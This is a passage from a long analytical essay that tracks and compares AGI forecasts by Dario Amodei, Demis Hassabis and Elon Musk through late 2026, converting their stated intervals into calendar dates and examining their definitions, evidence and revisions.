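In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that the effect of AI building better AI would be "smaller than you might imagine". By the time of his September post, he thought AI's work on AI was the main reason for the acceleration. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the footnote was about the years after powerful AI arrives, but the later one gives self-improvement a much larger role.

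Patel raised a different objection, that models can't learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, whereas a model does a passable job on the first day and never gets much better. Amodei answered that models start with far broader knowledge than any person and can pick up a lot from the material they are given, perhaps days or weeks' worth of human learning at a time. He thought this might be enough for a country of geniuses, and saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. Altman, by contrast, treated continual learning in July as a requirement for AGI. If he is right, Amodei's date depends on researchers solving it as well as on the current trend continuing.

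### Capability and spread through the economy

Amodei distinguishes between the date when powerful AI exists and the date when it has changed the economy. He told Patel that the models' capabilities are growing on one fast exponential and their adoption on another that follows it. He can therefore expect AI more capable than everyone in one to two years and still give it one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

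His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer working alone can start using it in minutes. At a large company, lawyers must approve it, security staff must check it, and executives must explain to managers two levels down why the company is spending millions on it and how 3,000 developers will get access. He thought large companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still months later than small ones.

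The delay is longer in medicine. Amodei argued that powerful AI could help defeat most diseases within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, which would mean 2032 to 2037 if it arrived in 2027. Cells take time to grow, trials on people take years, and some data can only come from new experiments. More intelligence would help scientists find ways around these limits gradually.

The distinction also explains why he doesn't spend as if powerful AI were about to make Anthropic rich. Fortune (2026) reported that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon but feared that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Because data centers take a year or two to build, he had to decide early in 2026 how much computing power to buy for 2027. He told Patel that if he committed to $1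 trillion a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He thought trillions in revenue might come a year or two after powerful AI, or possibly as much as five years after.

Patel suspected that slow adoption was mostly an excuse for models that weren't good enough. Hiring people is slow and risky too, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. This is a good argument against blaming every disappointment on slow customers, but it doesn't rule out some delay, because a company's security rules apply to even excellent software.

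The distinction could also make the forecast harder to disprove. If offices looked much the same in 2028, Amodei could say that powerful AI existed but businesses hadn't caught up. His remark that everyone in Washington would know makes that defense harder to use.

### Whether the date has moved

In these forecasts, relative dates run from when Amodei spoke:

| Date | Source | Powerful AI arrives | Confidence |
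|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | 2026 at the earliest | "Could", or much later |
| January 2025 | Amodei at Davos | 2027 or a little after | A guess |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | 2026 or 2027 | "Possibly" |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | 2030 at the latest | "Almost certainly" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic (web post) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "A decent chance" |
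| February 2026 | Patel | Early 2027 to early 2029 | About 50/50 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Likely, if scaling laws hold |

In January 2026 Amodei gave an estimate of one to two years for powerful AI, prefacing it with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". That 2024 essay had named 2026, then roughly one to two years away. Repeating the interval moved the date to 2027 or the start of 2028. He used the same interval again in June.

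The June forecast is about a year later than the one in Anthropic's web post, but it has hardly moved from what Amodei said at Davos, and his confidence has grown since then. The Davos remark is the fairer comparison because it was his own guess at when powerful AI would arrive, while the 2024 essay gave only an early possibility and the web post overstated it. Since 2026 is almost over, 2027 is the part of the "2026 or 2027" forecast that still matters.

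Anthropic gave 2030 as its outer bound in February 2025, and Altman gave the same year to Die Welt that September. Both expressed strong confidence, but Anthropic's forecast was bolder. Altman said he would be very surprised if there were no models by then that could do things people can't, whereas Anthropic was almost certain there would be AI equivalent to a whole country of geniuses.

It isn't clear that Amodei was still as sure of 2030 a year later. If he gave a 50% chance by early 2029 and 90% by early 2036, his estimate for the end of 2030 must lie between 50% and 90%, and "almost certainly" fits only the top of that range. He may well have been near the top, since much of the remaining 10% was for wars and other disasters that could delay AI by a decade. Patel, who had chosen the ten-year mark himself, never asked about 2030.

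## Demis Hassabis: from five to ten years down to two or three

In a conversation at Stanford's business school, Hassabis put AGI at about 2030, "plus or minus a year". McDowell (2026) published the transcript on 18 June 2026, three days before the Fortune article appeared. The article left Hassabis out, and his forecast does not fit its headline claim that Altman's rivals expected AI to surpass people even sooner than 2030.

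Altman also gave 2030 to Die Welt, but as an outer bound, while for Hassabis it was the middle of a range. Hassabis's forecast was therefore later, even before allowing for his stricter definition.

Software produced the Stanford transcript, which prints the year as "20, 30". Readers could mistake this for twenty or thirty years, but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes the same sentence with "2030". The conversation also took place about a month before it was published. The interviewer, Stanford's president Jonathan Levin, asks about something Hassabis had said "earlier this week" at a Google event, which took place in May.

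### The forecasts of 2025 and early 2026

Hassabis long held that AGI was at least five to ten years away, but early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five years, according to the Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). Counted from 2025, the earlier estimate of five to ten years means 2030 to 2035.

In 2025 Hassabis also gave a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans would exist by the end of the decade. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of that forecast in January 2026, when he and Amodei shared a stage at Davos. Hassabis answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

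His two forecasts from 2025 don't fit together very well. The middle of the five-to-ten-year range is around the end of 2032, at least two years after the date he gave even odds. But the even odds fit his later phrase, "three to five years", which in January 2026 meant early 2029 to early 2031. The apparent large cut at the start of 2026 may therefore just have been the same forecast in different words. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that news outlets give different figures for what he said at Davos and at the New Delhi summit in February.

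In a podcast interview that April, Hassabis said there was "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years, or by the spring of 2031. He replied "Not really" when the host asked whether that was closer than he used to think.

### From May to October 2026

Hassabis's timeline showed the first signs of shortening in May, when Axios spoke to him at Google's developer conference. *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. The range he gave at Stanford the same week also started at 2029.

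On 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for an American body to test the most advanced models before release. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". This sounds more urgent than "2030, plus or minus a year", but it is less precise and is consistent with expecting AGI in 2030. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he warned that within 18 months, freely downloadable models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. That would be around January 2028, before his date for AGI.

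He gave a range for AGI that July too, in an interview with the news site Semafor. The AI Corner reported it in *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*.

In his most recent forecast, given in an October interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. "It's soon," he told Cohen, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, and Kanchwala both wrote that he "now expects" AGI in that time. InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), makes the weaker claim that AGI *could* appear by then. None of the three gives a probability, so it is unclear whether two to three years is his central estimate or a hopeful one.

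### How much of the change is real

Converting the intervals into calendar dates separates the revisions from the passing of time:

| Hassabis spoke in | Forecast for AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| 2025, confirmed January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2029 or 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Three to five years | Early 2029 to early 2031 |
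| April 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 (Semafor) | Two to five years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| July 2026 (essay) | "A few short years" | None |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between mid-2025 and October 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's range fell from seven and a half years to two and a half. About 15 months of that five-year drop is time passing. The rest, a little over three and a half years, is a change in his forecast, if "five to ten years" was what he really believed. If his even odds better reflect his views in 2025, and the decade ends with 2030, he revised his forecast by only about 20 months.

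Hassabis's forecast changed less during 2026 than the headlines suggest. If he had kept the dates implied by "three to five years" in January, they would have been two and a quarter to four and a quarter years away by October, which he could have rounded to "two to four". He instead said "two to three", which took about one year off the far end.

The July range is consistent with this. Between July and October 2026, the latest date Hassabis allowed for moved from mid-2031 to the end of 2029. The earliest date he considered realistic did not get any sooner, since two years from July is slightly earlier than two years from October.

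The best comparison is between May and October, because Hassabis named a calendar year in May. In those five months, the middle of his range moved more than a year earlier, from 2030 to the spring of 2029, which is a real change of view. His forecast was now earlier than 2030, as Fortune had claimed of Altman's rivals in its headline. But by then Altman's own date for AGI was the end of 2026, so Hassabis was still more cautious.

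### Shane Legg's forecast from 2010

Hassabis told the podcast host in April that his timing hadn't really changed. When he and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with a third partner, Legg was writing blog posts that predicted when AGI would arrive. Hassabis recalled that they extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and concluded that AGI would take around 20 years, or until about 2030. He thought they were "pretty much on track".

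Few people in 2010 took AI seriously enough to forecast it, and the estimate has needed little adjustment since. Measured against Legg's date, Hassabis's 2025 forecast of "five to ten years" allowed for a delay of up to five years, and his October forecast is a year or two early. His forecasts have shifted around Legg's date more than they have moved steadily earlier.

Neither of them foresaw the route the technology took. Hassabis told Levin that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, learned language just from text on the internet. He had expected a system to need experience of acting in a real or simulated world. The forecast held despite this surprise, perhaps because it rests on something more reliable, such as the growth of computing power. Hassabis may also tend to read new evidence as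 confirming 2030, having worked toward that date for most of his career, and his agreement with his co-founder is not independent support for it.

### An AI with all the abilities of the brain

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that has all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in February 2026 that he had used this definition since he began working on AI 20 to 30 years earlier. He chose the brain as the standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, which was also part of why he studied neuroscience.

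He called it a "quite high bar", according to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). The word "all" makes it high, because a model that outperformed people at ninety-nine kinds of thinking but failed at one other would not qualify. The standard also seems to be the best that human brains can achieve, since he wants AGI to be capable of what Einstein did, not merely what a typical adult can do.

### The Einstein test

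The same evening, Hassabis proposed training an AI system on what people knew up to some year before one of Einstein's discoveries, then testing whether it makes the discovery itself. If it did, he would accept it as a full AGI.

Reports differ on the cut-off year. In the IISc transcript, Hassabis suggests "say 1911" and asks whether the system could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The transcript dates the theory to 1950, an obvious slip for 1915. Kanchwala also gives 1911. InternetUA and 程 give 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the discoveries to reproduce. 程 traces the 1901 version to February, but the February transcript has 1911. Hassabis may well have used both years, and the word "say" suggests he wasn't attached to a particular one.

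The two versions of the test are hard in different ways. In 1905 Einstein explained the photoelectric effect by treating light as packets of energy, showed how the jittering of tiny particles in water could reveal the existence of atoms, and worked out special relativity, from which he derived *E* = *mc*². A model with the 1901 cut-off would need to make several breakthroughs in separate areas of physics, although many of the puzzling experimental results had already been published.

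With the 1911 cut-off, the model would need to make only one discovery, general relativity, but it is a much deeper one that took Einstein about eight years. The model's reading could include special relativity and Einstein's first steps toward the new theory, such as his realization in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Starting with some of Einstein's own ideas would make this a weaker test of whether a machine can match his originality.

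Neither version would be easy to run. Existing models were trained on countless textbooks that cover relativity, so a laboratory would have to train a new one from scratch and exclude all later text, including modern introductions to old books. The writing that survives from before 1911 is also tiny compared with what today's models are trained on. If the model failed, the cause might be too little training data rather than a lack of creativity. The person asking the questions also knows the answer, and even the instruction "find a better theory of gravity" reveals which problem is worth solving. Hassabis considers choosing the problem harder than solving it. An independent researcher named Hla has tried a version of the test and judged the model's near misses to be sophisticated pattern matching, without real physical intuition.

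The test's result would also be hard to interpret. A model might derive general relativity but be unable to plan a house move, and so pass without meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI. Failure would not show that a model lacks general intelligence in the everyday sense, since every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein also failed to derive the theory. The test makes most sense as a check on scientific originality, which Hassabis thinks will be among the last abilities to arrive. One advantage over most definitions of AGI is that people could agree on whether a machine had rediscovered relativity.

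### What Hassabis says is missing

Hassabis told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI was not at the level of AGI yet, and named three gaps, which NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* sets out. He has added others elsewhere. Together they make up a fairly stable list:

- Models can't learn continually, a gap that Altman and Patel have also pointed out. Hassabis contrasts this with the brain, which probably replays the day's memories during sleep and works some of them into what it already knows.
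- They are poor at long-term planning. They can handle short tasks but can't form a coherent strategy that spans years.
- They are inconsistent. A model can reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get a simple problem wrong because someone phrased it differently. Hassabis calls this "jagged intelligence" and thinks a general intelligence shouldn't have such holes in it.
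- They have crude memories. Current models keep whatever they are working on in a long context window, the stretch of text they can take in at once, which he finds "a bit brute force".
- They can't ask good new questions. At Davos he described inventing a hypothesis or theory, as opposed to solving a problem that someone else has posed, as the highest level of scientific creativity.

He has long thought about the last of these. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, using strategies that people had not found in more than two thousand years. Hassabis sees this as the first time AI produced something novel, and he turned to science straight afterwards. But he considers finding new strategies a lower level of creativity than inventing a game as good as Go, which no AI system has done.

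Some items on the list delay AGI more than others. Better memory might come from ordinary engineering, but nobody knows what would make a machine good at choosing scientific questions. At IISc he suspected that a system would have to run its own experiments, as graduate students do, before it developed that skill. At Davos he thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, and in April he put the odds that AGI needs another breakthrough at about 50/50. He expects researchers to build any such breakthrough on top of today's large models, not to replace them.

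Hassabis also expects slower progress in science than in programming, because a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. Amodei shares this worry about tasks that are hard to check, but gives it less weight. Scientific discovery is close to the center of Hassabis's definition of AGI, so slow experiments affect his forecast more.

### Why the date moved

In May Hassabis told Axios why he was growing more confident. He thought the industry had found the right technical path, and he could see AI agents becoming useful and imagine how much better they would be in a year. He also pointed to "soft self-improvement," in which coding agents were making the engineers who build AI much more productive, though AI was not yet improving on its own. At Stanford that week, he said several things were arriving sooner than he had expected.

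These reasons resemble Altman's case for early dates and have the same weakness, since faster engineering doesn't by itself close the gaps on Hassabis's list. In January, Hassabis was unsure whether AI could keep improving AI without a person in the loop, though he thought it might speed things up if it could.

The October change is harder to explain. Hunt says it is an open question what technical progress persuaded Hassabis, and Kanchwala gives no reason. According to InternetUA, Hassabis still distinguished AGI from current models by its ability to reason consistently and propose original ideas, both of which were on his February list of gaps. He shortened the forecast without announcing that any of the gaps had closed, so he presumably expected researchers to close them faster than he had thought in the spring.

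In May Hassabis admitted to Axios that he had chosen some terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", to be "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. He was not talking about his dates, and in the same interview he kept to 2030. At Stanford he criticized some of his peers for being "way too certain".

Hassabis's forecast depends on the race between companies as well as on the science. He told Levin that he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best scientists checking each step. He guessed that AGI might have arrived ten years later that way. The testing body proposed in his July essay could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the dangers became serious enough, which could push AGI past 2029.

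## Elon Musk: smarter than any human within a year or two

Musk also spoke at Davos in January 2026, the same week as Hassabis and Amodei. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he told BlackRock CEO Larry Fink that there might be AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He thought AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031.

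News stories often quote only one of these dates, so Musk's forecast can seem either years earlier than Altman's 2030 or about the same, depending on which date they quote.

### Forecasts from 2020 to 2025

In July 2020 Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which meant by mid-2025. He didn't yet distinguish between AI smarter than any one human and AI smarter than all humans combined.

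Musk made the distinction in April 2024, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be smarter than "any one human" around the end of 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, gives a longer extract in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). In it, Musk added that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, around spring 2029.

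That December, Musk posted on X that AI was increasingly likely to become smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and might become smarter than all people combined by 2027 or 2028. He put the chance of the latter happening by 2030 at about 100%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the end-of-2025 forecast as missed. By September 2025, when Fortune published the first version of its article on Altman, Musk had already changed the date and expected AI to surpass the smartest human by 2026.

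A month later he put the chance that Grok 5, a model xAI was then developing, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising, so he still expected it to fall short. AI could still become smarter than any individual human in 2026, but only if a later model or a competitor's got there soon afterwards.

### Forecasts since the SpaceX share offering

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX. Less than two weeks after SpaceX's stock market launch in June 2026, Musk replied to a post by Diamandis with another forecast. Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026) reported that he expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within four to five years.

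In July he told The Economist much the same. "Roughly five years is my guess," he said of AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript. The magazine's article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reported that this may happen "within five years", which turns his central estimate into an outer bound.

On 31 August Musk returned to the shorter timescale. He posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 and explained that he meant anything that doesn't require "shaping atoms".

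Musk has since made bold claims without saying when they would come true. In October he wrote that a super-persuasive superintelligence would overpower many people's judgment, possibly including his own, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*. On a Tablet Magazine podcast published on 1 December, he said digital intelligence would exceed humanity's by several orders of magnitude. Even trillions of people could not compete with it, he said, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026). 凤凰网's account of the podcast gives no year for this either.

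### How far the dates have moved

In this table, a bare year means the end of that year, and relative dates run from when Musk spoke:

| Musk spoke in | AI smarter than any one person | Time away | AI smarter than everyone combined | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Before mid-2025 ("humans" in general) | Under 5 years | No date | |
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | 21 months | Spring 2029 | 5 years |
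| December 2024 | End of 2025 | 12 months | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 | 3 to 4 years, 6 at most |
| September 2025 | 2026 | 15 months | No date | |
| January 2026 | Perhaps 2026, 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 years |
| June 2026 | No date | | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | 4 to 5 years |
| July 2026 | No date | | Mid-2031 | About 5 years |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 (digital tasks only) | 16 months | No date | |

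Since 2024, Musk has predicted that AI smarter than any one person is between about one and two years away. From April 2024 to August 2026, his predicted date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. It moved 24 months later in a little under 29 months, so it was only about five months closer by the end of that period.

Musk's date for AI that surpasses all humans combined has also slipped, though it looks steadier because 2030 keeps coming up. He said "five years" in April 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, which would mean spring 2029, early 2031 and mid-2031. The predicted date became 27 months later over the 27 months between the first and last interviews.

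Musk's December 2024 post makes this harder to excuse as loose talk. He then thought it practically certain that AI would surpass all of humanity by 2030, but his best guess in July 2026 was a date about half a year after that deadline. Altman and Hassabis have moved their dates earlier since 2024, while Musk has moved his later.

Marcus argues that the August post was the old forecast with the date "quietly" pushed back from 2025 to 2027, which is only partly fair. Doing every digital task at a superhuman level is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person, since a very intelligent system could still be bad at editing video. The August date also matches the latest date Musk gave at Davos, so he had not moved it since January. But in January he had also said that AI might reach that point by the end of 2026, a possibility he no longer mentioned in August.

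Marcus also complains of Musk's "absolute confidence", and the December 2024 post is a good example. Most of Musk's AI predictions that give a date are more careful. He said "my guess" and "probably" to Tangen, "might" to Fink, and "may" to The Economist.

### The case from computing power

Musk bases his forecast mainly on the growth of AI hardware. He told Tangen that the amount of AI hardware coming online was increasing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. He said researchers were also making "many, many" software breakthroughs, which let the same chips do more.

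At that pace, the forecast for everyone combined doesn't need a precise measure of intelligence, because a tenfold error in estimating how many computer chips match a human brain shifts the date by only one year. Suppose all the AI in the world now does as much thinking as 80,000 people. If the total grows tenfold each year, it will match 8 billion people in five years. If the true starting figure is only 8,000, it will take six.

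The weakness is that the date depends almost entirely on the growth rate. If the total only doubled each year, the same increase from 80,000 people to 8 billion would take nearly 17 years.

Musk's revisions also count against the argument. If hardware grew tenfold a year, as he said, a two-year delay means that outsmarting any one person takes about a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed in 2024. Alternatively, growth was slower than he said, or hardware was never the main obstacle. Musk hasn't explained which assumption he changed.

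### Electricity, data centers and space

At Davos, Musk described electricity as a serious limit on that growth. Chip production was rising exponentially, he said, but outside China the electricity supply was growing by only a few percent a year. He thought that by the end of 2026 chipmakers might be producing more chips than anyone could power.

China was his exception. He estimated that it was installing over 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Because the sun doesn't always shine, he divided this by four or five and got about 250 gigawatts of steady power, half of what the United States uses on average. This helps explain why he told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead in AI at some point.

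His companies are trying to get around the limit. SpaceX, which has a financial interest in the forecast, told investors in October that it was confident it would add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. It also planned capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Ten gigawatts is about 2% of average American electricity use, by Musk's figure.

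This is an enormous project, but it is still far too small to sustain tenfold growth for long. If SpaceX added ten times as much each year, it would need 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 1,000 in 2029, twice what the United States uses. Newer chips do more work with the same power, but their efficiency improves by far less than tenfold a year.

Musk's answer is to put data centers in orbit. He told Fink that a solar panel there produces about five times as much energy as on the ground, because there is no night, bad weather or atmosphere in the way. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two years, or by January 2029 at the latest. The plan depends on cheap launches. Musk expected a fully reusable rocket to cut the cost of reaching space a hundredfold, and hoped SpaceX would prove in 2026 that its Starship is fully reusable.

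If all this works on schedule, orbital data centers would have about two years to grow before the date Musk gives for AI surpassing all of humanity. They could do little to help fulfill the forecast about digital tasks, because its deadline at the end of 2027 comes before the date by which Musk was sure space would be cheaper.

### The role of robots

Musk said in the Economist interview that once AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence, there will be nothing it can't do better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". Of his claims, this one depends most on robots, because it includes jobs like plumbing and nursing, which a chatbot can't do without a body.

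He told Fink that the output of a robot workforce is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots, and predicted that robots would eventually outnumber people. In January 2026 Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was doing simple tasks in the company's factory. Musk expected it to do more complex tasks by the end of the year, and thought Tesla would sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

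The strongest form of the argument is that robots could also speed up AI. Robots that made solar panels and built power stations would increase the supply of electricity, which limits how much AI can run. Altman makes a similar argument about robots building data centers.

For now, the multiplication gives a very small number. Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's plans, and Brooks replied that no humanoid robot in use was close to even 1% as productive as a person. That is a strong objection to the July claim about doing everything better, but it doesn't affect the August forecast, which leaves out physical work.

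### No agreed way to check

Musk did not tell Fink what he meant by "smarter", and Fink did not ask. If the measure is breadth of knowledge, a model that knows more law, medicine and chemistry than anyone alive might already qualify. If the system has to beat the best specialist in every subject, or learn a new job as quickly as a good apprentice, the threshold is far higher.

Musk's larger forecast has a different problem, because he describes it in two ways. In April 2024 he compared total amounts of computing, and in the December 2026 podcast he again talked about the quantity of digital intelligence. In July 2026 he went from saying AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence to saying it would do everything better than people. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as fifty thousand amateurs have far more combined brainpower than one concert pianist but can't play a concerto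 as well.

In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, Bersin objects that "intelligence" is a loaded word and that being human is what intelligence is all about. He is right that Musk never says what he means by it. But if intelligence means being human, no machine could have it, and the forecast would be false by definition.

The word "superintelligence" is also becoming less useful as a threshold for forecasts, because it may now include chatbots that already exist. According to Kommersant, President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", and Musk welcomed the change.

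The August post is the easiest of Musk's forecasts to check. Because he wrote "anything digital", a single computer task that people still do better at the end of 2027 would refute it. But he didn't say whether an internal system would count or who would choose the tasks. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 forecast and the new one, which would have forced them to agree on a test, and that Musk never responded.

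## What each leader counts as surpassing humans

In September 2026, three weeks after his post about digital work, Musk made a broader prediction that AI would outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. A Russian report, Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, has "2028 at the latest". "Every field" could mean every academic subject, or it could also include manual trades such as plumbing. Musk was responding to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had suggested that science would come to depend on computing, so Musk may have been thinking mainly of academic subjects.

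With that addition, these are the leaders' latest dated forecasts as of early December 2026, with the earliest first:

| Leader and date of statement | What has to happen | Forecast date | Kind of date | Which systems count | Mental or physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI has a system it would call AGI | End of 2026 | Central estimate | Internal | Unclear |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Central estimate, if scaling laws hold | Internal or released | Mental, plus machines run by computer |
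| Musk, September 2026 | AI outperforms people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Central estimate, then outer bound | Not stated | Unclear |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all the brain's cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Probably a central estimate | Not stated | Mental |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds all humans combined | About mid-2031 | Central estimate | Not stated | Both |

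Musk has a row for each of his two thresholds, which are about three years apart. อินโฟเควสท์'s *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026), a Thai report on his Economist interview, gives five years in its headline for AI to become smarter than humans, but Musk meant all humans combined. A reader who saw only that headline would think Musk was the most cautious of the four.

The order was different in June 2026, when Fortune published its comparison. By the end of that month the newest forecasts were these:

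| Leader and date of statement | What has to happen | Forecast date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Perhaps 2026, 2027 at the latest | Early possibility, then outer bound |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Central estimate, if scaling laws hold |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | About early 2028 | A possibility |
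| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | Probable by then |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AI has all the brain's cognitive abilities | 2030, plus or minus a year | Central estimate |
| Altman, September 2025 | Models do things people can't | 2030 | Outer bound |
| Musk, June 2026 | AI exceeds all humans combined | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | Central estimate |

In June, Altman's forecast date was later than Musk's and Amodei's, roughly as Fortune's headline claimed. Two months later, his date was the earliest. The headline was then wrong, because none of his rivals expected their own version of the event before the end of 2026. The change is largest relative to Hassabis. Altman's date for AGI is now more than two years earlier than the middle of Hassabis's range.

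Kanchwala notes that Hassabis's "two to three years" matches a forecast Amodei made at Davos in January 2025, but warns that their definitions differ. The two forecasts also count from different dates, so Amodei's period ends between early 2027 and early 2028, well over a year before Hassabis's range.

Altman and Hassabis may agree about the technology and disagree only about words, because a system could meet OpenAI's definition long before it could do what Einstein did. Differences in wording explain less of the disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to do original science and handle jobs that last for weeks, which are among the things Hassabis finds missing from today's models. Amodei still expects it more than a year before Hassabis expects AGI. Hassabis's "all" is stricter than Amodei's "most relevant fields", but that difference seems unlikely to account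 for the whole gap between their forecasts.

### Things that people cannot do

Altman's condition for 2030 was extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot. AI met that condition in 2026, and the best evidence is in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite, as one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in this way under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

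Altman's condition is hard to apply because of the word "cannot". Mathematicians had not solved the problem, but they might have eventually, and some may have been close. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is a weaker example of something people cannot do, though the speed is still remarkable.

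A count of many solved problems is more convincing than any single solution. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Even if people working without AI had found a quarter of the 32 solutions, the remaining 24 would be six times that record.

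djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is only good at searching for counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying enough cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The problems are ranked by fame rather than difficulty, so some of the 32 may have been easier than their reputation suggests. But many good mathematicians have usually tried the famous problems.

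AI researchers recently thought Altman's condition would be hard to meet, though it looks easy in hindsight. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, has since risen from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

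These results also come close to what Altman told Die Welt would start to feel like superintelligence. Yet in the TIME interview, shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement, he still said superintelligence "may happen" in the future, a remark Marcus quotes. In December he still described humanity as on the eve of the singularity. He now seems to require more of superintelligence than he did in Berlin, or the same abilities in many more subjects.

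### Two definitions of AGI at OpenAI

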